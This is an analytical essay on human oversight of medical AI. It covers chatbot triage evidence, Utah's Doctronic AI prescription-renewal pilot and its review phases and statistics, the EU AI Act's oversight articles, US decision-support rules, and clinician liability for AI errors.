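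Doctors are certainly a less perfect standard than the tests imply. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the urgency of their psychiatric cases, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. But the 10 to 15% can't be compared with a chatbot's score on invented cases, because those cases may be much harder or easier than a doctor's usual patients. And few people with an internet connection have a chatbot as their only source of advice. The Oxford control group had a search engine and the NHS website but no doctor, and they did at least as well as the people with chatbots.

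Some simple arithmetic shows why the alternative matters so much. Take people who have a real emergency. Let g be the share who would go to hospital without any advice from a chatbot, a the share whom the chatbot would tell to go, based on what they type, and f the share who follow its advice when it contradicts their own plan. If the chatbot is equally accurate for everyone, then

share who go to hospital = g + f(a − g).

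Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of emergencies, and half of users follow its advice when they disagree with it. If 70 of 100 people having an emergency would have gone to hospital anyway, 80 now go. If 95 would have gone anyway, only 92 or 93 now go, because more people decide against going on the chatbot's advice than decide to go. The same chatbot can therefore save lives among people who put off seeking care and lead to deaths among people who don't. This calculation probably overstates the benefit, since people who hesitate tend to have vaguer symptoms, which chatbots also tend to miss. It also ignores the harm of sending healthy people to hospital.

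There is good evidence that chatbots give some people bad advice, but much less evidence of how many people that advice has harmed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes a study in which experts and laypeople both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to be correct. The review notes that the study did not measure actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment. Rowe cites a finding that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of what it told them. That is the right decision for someone with a cold, and the survey can't distinguish such people from those who needed a doctor. Individual cases of alleged harm are also hard to assess, because a transcript can prove what the chatbot advised but not what the person would otherwise have done.

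A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people with new symptoms to use a chatbot or whatever they would have used otherwise, then following both groups through their medical records. Researchers would count serious illnesses treated late, unnecessary visits and deaths, and report the results separately for people who have no doctor. The trial would have to be very large, because if one person in 200 had an emergency, a group of 10,000 would include only about 50 emergencies. It would also be hard to keep the control group away from AI, because search engines now show AI summaries, which were in limited use at the time of the Oxford study.

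*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used parts of this design. Researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot while they booked hospital appointments online, and linked its use to their clinical records. This can show how a chatbot changes what happens in and after the consultation, but not how many people it keeps away from hospital, because everyone in the experiment had already decided to go.

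## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions. The system's decision can go to a pharmacy as an order for medicine, so a mistake could do harm more directly than bad advice from a chatbot, which someone has to act on first. In the first phase, a physician checks every renewal, but the plan is to end these checks once the system has proved reliable. Much of the dispute over the trial is about how much evidence that should require.

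### The sandbox and the agreement

In a regulatory sandbox, a government relaxes particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to find out whether the rules should change. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign off on each trial. A trial lasts up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, and the state can end it at any time. The sandbox can relax only state rules, though the FDA has indicated that autonomous prescribing is outside its remit, according to Deseret News (2026).

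Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced it in January. It lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The company also left injectable drugs off the list.

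To renew a prescription, a patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers the AI's questions about why they take the drug, whether it works, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests that were due. The AI interprets these answers to decide whether the drug should continue. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it sends the request to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients pay $4 per renewal.

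The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the AI's use, or against a physician whose name is on the prescription but who has had no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The office now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability and must either insure themselves against malpractice by the AI or be able to cover the cost.

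Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but the physician may have approved it only by setting the AI's protocol, without reviewing the patient's case.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three steps:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
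| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Only phase one has an expert in the loop as defined earlier. On Liu and Liu's scale, the system moves from A2 to A3 when phase two begins.

Published accounts of the phases differ. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford University, gives the threshold as 250 patients, which matches the agreement. Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The state says the threshold used to be 250 filled prescriptions in total but is now 250 in each medication group. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires reviewing all of them.

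Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients. Counting separately for each drug group makes the requirement stricter. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list moves to phase two. But one class contains both aspirin and the blood thinner apixaban, which can cause severe bleeding, so a group could qualify mainly through renewals of its safest drug.

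The agreement names the measures the state will use, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark for them. Moving to phase two requires the office's approval.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

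For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

The 91% describes only the top row. Patient safety depends more on the right-hand column, which contains the 258 requests that a physician would not have approved as they stood. The AI escalated 193 of these, a sensitivity of 75% if the first physician's opinion is the standard. It recommended renewal in 655 of the 742 cases that the physician would have renewed, a specificity of 88%.

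The 65 cases can't all be counted as dangerous errors, because a missing laboratory result doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its physicians and its AI disagreed. The highest rating was "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial.

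The state welcomed the overcaution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Unless the system also gets better at telling which requests need a physician, such tuning would remove some of the 193 escalations that physicians wanted along with some of the 87 unnecessary ones.

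### How 91% became 97%

When a physician disagreed with a recommendation to renew, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses this figure and calls the results "very reasonable".

A second look given only to disagreements can never lower the agreement rate. If the first physician agrees in a share a of cases, and the second sides with the AI in a share s of the rest, then

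reported agreement = a + (1 − a)s,

which is at least a whatever the second physician does. Here a is 91%, so s must have been about two thirds. A second physician who tossed a coin would have raised the figure to 95.5%.

A fair second review would also cover cases where the first physician agreed with the AI, since a colleague might have objected to some of those. Suppose two physicians review every case, and each independently approves 91% of the AI's recommendations. At least one would approve in 99% of cases, and both would approve in 83%. The state could report either figure as "agreement" for the same AI.

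The second reviews still show that physicians often disagree about whether they have enough information to renew a drug, so the first physician's objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, the AI's decisions resemble those of an ordinary reviewer, at least given the information the AI collects.

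The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high agreement rate. Even an honest employee who knows that the company hopes to remove the review step may give a borderline case the benefit of the doubt. In phase one, reviewers also see the AI's recommendation before they decide, which makes automation bias more likely. The state has begun an independent review, which could reduce the conflict of interest. It would reduce automation bias only if the new reviewers judged the cases before seeing the AI's answer.

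### Agreement and safety

High agreement with physicians can be easy to achieve, because most people who ask to renew a long-term drug should probably keep taking it. If only two requests in 100 should be refused, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 98% of the time and miss every patient who needed to stop. Doctronic's AI does not approve everything, since it escalates more than a quarter of requests. Even so, reports of its agreement rate should include the share of unsuitable requests it catches.

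Agreement also can't reveal what neither the AI nor the reviewer knew, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. For example, a man who has used metformin for diabetes for years might have kidneys that have begun to fail, which can make his dose unsafe. A hospital blood test has recorded the decline, but he feels well and doesn't know the result. Surescripts shows that he has collected his tablets on time. The AI asks sensible questions, he answers honestly, and it recommends renewal. The reviewing physician agrees after reading the same answers.

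The policy memorandum acknowledges this gap. It describes Surescripts as a record of dispensed drugs, while a full health record may also contain blood tests, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. Its example is a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable.

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record. Its reasons were that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that many renewals already happen with little information. Covering physicians approve requests from a queue with limited review, telehealth companies renew drugs without having the patients' records, and Utah pharmacists can dispense emergency refills without a physician. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and record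 why any patients decline.

It is fair to compare the AI with ordinary practice, but the memorandum lists weaknesses in the comparison. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records also matter most in long-term disease, which is the main use of Doctronic's system. The memorandum assures readers that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but this is hard to reconcile with its own proposals, which require laboratory results for apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

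### What a clean record can prove

According to the state's status report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The more cases the trial covered, the more reassuring this is.

Let p be the chance that a renewal harms the patient. If the cases are independent, the chance of no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

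(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases with no harm | Harm rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | Above 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | Above 0.24%, or about 1 in 400 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A phase one with no harm can't rule out a true harm rate of 1.2%, though it doesn't suggest that the rate is near that. A system that harmed one patient in 100 would get through 250 cases without harming anyone about 8% of the time, and one that harmed one in 200 would do so about 29% of the time. At a million renewals a year, a rate of one in 200 would mean 5,000 people harmed.

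Physician reviews in phase three would take a long time to fill the gap. If physicians reviewed 10% of renewals, the system would have to process 300,000 before they had checked 30,000. At 5%, it would have to process 600,000.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because the bound holds only if somebody notices every harm. If a patient bleeds while taking a renewed blood thinner and goes to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, the company may never learn of it. If only a share d of harms is reported, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so 250 cases with half of the harms reported rule out only rates above 2.4%. Slow harms, such as those from a dose that no longer suits the patient's kidneys, may also appear after the trial ends.

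The bound also applies to the sample's mix of drugs as a whole, not to each drug. With 192 drugs and 250 cases, most drugs would have only one or two renewals each. Even ten renewals of a single drug without harm would leave open a harm rate of up to 26% (calculated exactly, because 3/n is inaccurate for small samples). A good record with vitamin D is no evidence about apixaban, even though renewing vitamin D doesn't itself call for 30,000 test cases.

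Another limitation of phase one is that a physician approves each renewal before the patient gets the drug, so the absence of harm reflects both the AI's recommendations and the physician's review. To learn how the AI would do alone, the state has to consider what would have happened if no one had reviewed the AI's recommendations. The 65 disagreements per 1,000 are more useful for this than the number of incidents.

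### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It also objected to treating renewals as routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this review could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

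The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the ordinary standard of care. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the trial. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have agreed on it in a public meeting.

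The reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, in which the AI would act before any physician had seen the request. In phase two, a physician might not find a mistake until after the patient had started taking the pills.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to support the board. It argued that a renewal is also a check-up, because a physician who reviews the request may discover that a disease is getting worse or that the drug is causing harm. It also argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that a system is safe. It opposed any autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen,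 objected that physician review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

The check-up argument is strongest for patients whose physicians actually reassess them. A patient who has to see a physician to get more pills may have their blood pressure taken or mention a new symptom, and an easier renewal removes that opportunity. But a physician who approves 40 requests from a queue between appointments isn't reassessing each patient, and the AI's interview may be more thorough. The agreement preserves some check-ups by limiting how many times a patient can renew before a visit, though the protection this gives depends on the limit for each drug.

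Doctronic's founders reply that the greater danger is patients going without their medicine. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they cite 125,000 American deaths a year from people not taking their drugs as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including side effects and forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals could therefore prevent only some of the deaths. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

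As with chatbots, a randomised trial could compare the two risks directly. Even a careful review of the AI's decisions can't show how many patients would have run out of medicine without it.

### Changes to the trial and the newer pilots

In response to the dispute, the state set up a working group with the Medical Board and arranged for outside evaluators to check the reported data. Outside testing found weaknesses under adversarial use, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

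The state removed flecainide (a drug for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) from the list. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and had some riskier drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on it until members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public. More expert scrutiny therefore improved the trial, although these experts were checking the rules and not individual patients.

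For apixaban and two similar drugs, the policy memorandum proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting medicines before every refill, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. For steroids such as prednisone, the memorandum proposed banning autonomous renewal of short courses and requiring regular physician visits for long-term users. These rules would restore part of the check-up for the drugs where skipping it is most dangerous.

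Utah has meanwhile approved four more pilots:

| Pilot | What the AI does | Phase reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs | Phase one, seven months into the partnership |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs | Not stated in the state's summary |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels | Launched in autumn 2026, starting with full physician review |
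| August AI | Renews routine prescriptions | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Plans pelvic floor exercises for women | Not begun by 8 October 2026 |

Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing beyond it required a new decision by the state.

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, then on more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects, and it can't renew antipsychotics. The pass marks are demanding, but a company can also meet them by escalating every difficult case or using lenient reviewers.

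Nolla's pilot goes further than the others because it allows first prescriptions, as ABC News reported in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Nolla's system must diagnose the patient from photographs of the face and answers to set questions, whereas a renewal starts from a diagnosis that a clinician has already made. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that some patients were already receiving prescriptions.

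ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state describes requirements that are stricter in some respects. Two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, and the pilot can advance only with at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops.

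Finding no harm in 100 patients would rule out only harm rates above 3%, which would be far too weak a test for a blood thinner. That test is easier to defend for acne, because the system can choose only from approved topical treatments, not pills, and most of their side effects are mild and reversible. It also excludes minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in earlier cases, but this figure has the same limits as Doctronic's.

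In a pilot like Nolla's, any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. All three October pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In its slides for the Medical Board, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

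## Human oversight as a legal requirement, and the objections to it

Utah plans to reduce physician review once an AI system has a good enough record. The European Union (EU) has instead made human oversight a legal duty for most medical AI, although the duty has not yet taken effect. American law exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check its advice. Critics of both approaches argue that clinicians often can't check AI output well, and that they may be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing.

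### What the EU asks of developers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. In medicine, these are likely to include diagnostic tools, decision-support software and triage algorithms (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The Act has one article on human oversight for the companies that develop such systems and another for the organisations that use them, such as hospitals.

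The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
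- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for as long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where the MASAI trial needed two years to count interval cancers. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

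Neither article requires an expert in the loop as defined earlier. The overseers have to be human and competent, but they don't have to review each case before the output takes effect. An autonomous eye-screening system could probably comply if trained staff monitored it and could overrule it or switch it off. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, but the Act has no such rule for cancer diagnoses. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

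The provision on automation bias is weak because knowing about the bias may not help much. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, physicians who had learned to evaluate AI answers critically still made less accurate diagnoses when the advice contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn radiologists about automation bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans they have to read in an hour.

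Dennstädt and colleagues illustrate good oversight with a hypothetical example. A hospital buys an AI system to recommend treatments for advanced breast cancer at its tumour board, where specialists plan treatment together. Staff first test the system on 100 past cases. Doctors learn that the developer trained it mainly on North American and European patients, so they should look more carefully at its advice for patients of Asian or African descent. If the AI disagrees with the board's initial consensus, the members must discuss its reasons. A designated doctor can turn off the recommendations and leave only the patient's data on the screen.

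The rule about disagreement doesn't prompt a discussion when the board and the AI make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes will be more common if members see the AI's recommendation before they form their own view. The hospital in the example also tracks how often doctors override the AI, but a low rate could mean either that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking it.

### The delay, and who may escape the duties

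Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 14 and 26 of the Act will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the law firm Cooley. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including those for emergency patient triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. Until the rules apply, hospitals have to rely on existing law on medical devices and negligence.

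Some products may stay exempt for much longer. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. A diagnostic system launched in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2035 without meeting Article 14. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which gives developers a reason to put off improvements. (Cooley lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.)

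The 2026 regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law gives equal protection. The Commission can limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Hospitals will still need competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

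These rules may change again before they take effect. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, says the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for these devices. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, as reported in Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

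### The American test for decision-support software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software helps determine whether the FDA regulates it at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
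3. It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, but one that suggests a drug and shows the doctor the guideline and laboratory results behind the suggestion could meet all four. The FDA expects clinicians to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions", according to guidance quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*.

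The fourth condition requires that a clinician be able to review the advice, but it doesn't require evidence that clinicians do so in practice or catch errors when they do. In the trial of 457 clinicians described earlier, a biased model's bad advice made clinicians less accurate, and its explanations restored little of the lost accuracy. The reasons a language model gives may also differ from what actually led to its answer.

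In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the test. It had generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device, partly because people are more likely to defer to software that gives one answer than to software that gives a list. It now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore no longer need to add bad options just to make a list. But deciding that only one option is appropriate is a medical judgement, and the developer may make it before any clinician does.

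The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. Patients can read the reasons for a recommendation but often lack the knowledge to judge them, so the fourth condition would give patients little protection. However, software counts as a device only if its intended use is medical, which depends largely on what the maker claims. OpenAI, for example, states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment.

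The EU has a similar gap. Dennstädt and colleagues classify as lower-risk both chatbots that give general health information and symptom checkers on hospital websites. The main duty in this category is to tell people they are dealing with AI, though a symptom checker meant for diagnosis might count as a medical device and face stricter rules. Under both systems, the people least able to spot an error may be using the least regulated software.

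### Who can license an AI prescriber

In the United States, the federal government regulates medical technology and the states regulate doctors. AI prescribing doesn't fit neatly into either category. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives describe their system as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Some experts believe it falls under the FDA because it directly affects medical care. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

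If the FDA continues to treat autonomous prescribing as outside its remit, software that renews a prescription for a blood thinner could face less federal scrutiny than software that marks a shadow on a mammogram.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if state law authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system. A waiver like Utah's would not be enough on its own. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

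ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

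### The case against relying on individual clinicians

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators expect too much of individual clinicians, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. He notes that medical AI can have flaws that appear only in a new setting. One model for detecting pneumonia worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Smaller and poorer hospitals often can't afford to test software themselves, so the job falls to the doctor who uses it. That doctor may know little about AI, has little time and is prone to automation bias. Price also cites research in which clinicians often failed to identify flawed or biased models, even with tools meant to expose the problem.

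Some flaws are almost impossible for one doctor to detect. Suppose a system misses 20% of cases of a disease in one ethnic group and 10% in everyone else. A doctor who sees 20 cases from that group in a year should expect four misses instead of two. But even if the group's true rate were 10%, chance alone would produce four or more misses in about 13% of years. The doctor would also have to learn of every miss, which is unlikely. A regulator or hospital network with data on thousands of patients could find the difference easily.

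In the short term, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians a limited, clearly defined oversight role, with training and support. In the long term, he wants the FDA to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where medical expertise is scarce, with experts checking random samples of their output. His argument is strongest for flaws that show up only across many patients, and weaker for errors a doctor can see at the bedside, such as when the software rates a patient who is struggling to breathe as stable. Random checks would usually find errors only after they had affected someone, and the places where independent AI could help most also have the fewest people who would notice its mistakes.

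*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, shows why even a doctor who suspects an error may not correct it. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's result could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the doctor overrides the AI and it turns out to be right, the patient's cancer treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this form of oversight relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients while reliably catching the errors of complex software.

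In the team-error formula, pressure to agree with the AI lowers the share of AI errors that physicians fix, even if they are no worse at recognising them. It also lowers the share of correct answers they wrongly override, so it doesn't always make the result worse. But it may lead to too many biopsies. A biopsy is also the easier decision to defend when the AI clears a nodule that the doctor finds suspicious, so a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to order one whenever either of them suspects cancer.

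In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025), Raj Rattan shares the concern that reviewers may add more errors than they fix as AI improves. Rattan advises Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes. He still considers clinicians essential for now, because AI can't fully understand a patient's values and circumstances, and someone has to discuss uncertainty and obtain consent.

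### What a clinician can add

Rattan's point about values and circumstances is a good reply to Price, because it concerns a different task from finding errors in software. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child with complex heart disease who takes several drugs. An AI system predicts a high risk of side effects from one of them and suggests changing the treatment. If an equally effective drug is available, switching makes sense. But if the current drug is keeping the child stable and the alternatives are dangerous, it may be better to continue it and monitor the child closely.

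The AI's prediction could be correct in both cases. The doctor has to decide what to do about it, using information about the alternatives and the family's wishes that the software may not have. Evidence that clinicians are bad at identifying flawed models doesn't show that they are bad at making this decision. But the argument supports oversight only by clinicians who have the extra information. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary has no more context than the AI. A system could also ask about the family's wishes itself, though it might not ask the questions that matter.

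Another common reply is that a named person should remain answerable for each decision, so that a licensing board can discipline a careless doctor. Tambone and colleagues agree that responsibility must not disappear, but object to placing all of it on the last human in the process. They want developers, hospitals and clinicians each to answer for their own part. A hospital could then answer for choosing a system, and the developer for its accuracy. Answerability is therefore a weaker reason than context for having a clinician review every case.

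### Making review more than a signature

Hospitals can also improve the conditions in which clinicians review AI output. Tambone and colleagues argue that a duty to supervise is meaningless if the clinician lacks the time, information, training, authority or support to do it. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this. But together with Article 26 and the experiments described in earlier sections, it suggests that a reviewer needs at least:

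1. enough time to reach their own conclusion
2. information that doesn't come from the AI, such as the original images, the full record or a conversation with the patient
3. the skill to do the task without AI, and knowledge of the particular system's common errors
4. a chance to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, at least in cases where a mistake would be serious
5. authority to overrule or stop the system, without having to justify disagreement more thoroughly than agreement
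6. somewhere to send a doubtful case, such as a specialist or an in-person appointment
7. feedback on which decisions turned out to be wrong.

Utah's first phase met only some of these conditions. The physicians could refuse a renewal, but they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding and judged the case on the information the AI had collected.

Meeting all seven would be expensive. A physician who signs 200 AI-written plans in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper review took ten minutes, the same plans would take 33 hours, which is more than four physicians could do in a day. The extra labor could cancel much of the saving that made the AI attractive. Hospitals could instead review fewer cases more carefully, much as the MASAI trial reserved its second radiologist for the most suspicious mammograms. But unreviewed cases would then depend entirely on the AI's accuracy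 and its ability to identify the doubtful ones.

### Who pays for an error

Clinicians may be liable for the AI's mistakes even when their review was never likely to catch them. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine, because the clinician absorbs the legal blame for advice they can't fully understand and had little part in producing. Lawton and colleagues see the same problem in cars. In many Tesla crashes, Autopilot handed back control less than a second before impact, so the human was legally driving but had no time to react.

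Patients in England are likely to sue the clinician rather than the AI's developer, because a negligence claim against the clinician is easier to establish. To sue the developer for a defective product, the patient has to identify and prove a fault in opaque software, which is expensive and requires expert witnesses. The relevant law, from 1987, also appears not to cover software sold without hardware. The clinician's employer usually pays, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can try to recover some of the money from the developer, unless the developer's contract rules this out.

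The outcome for the patient depends on who made the decision and on what the developer has promised:

| Arrangement | Who is likely to pay | What the patient has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician signs | The clinician's employer or insurer | That the clinician was negligent and this caused the harm |
| The developer accepts liability | The developer or its insurer | That the error is one the developer agreed to cover |
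| The patient acts alone on the AI's advice | Often the patient | That the software was defective and its advice caused the harm |

A clinician's signature on an AI-assisted decision can help an injured patient, because the clinician's employer can usually afford to pay compensation. But if no reasonable clinician would have caught the error, a negligence claim should fail, and the patient may get nothing even though the AI was wrong. The developer, who could fix the fault for every future patient, may pay nothing in either case.

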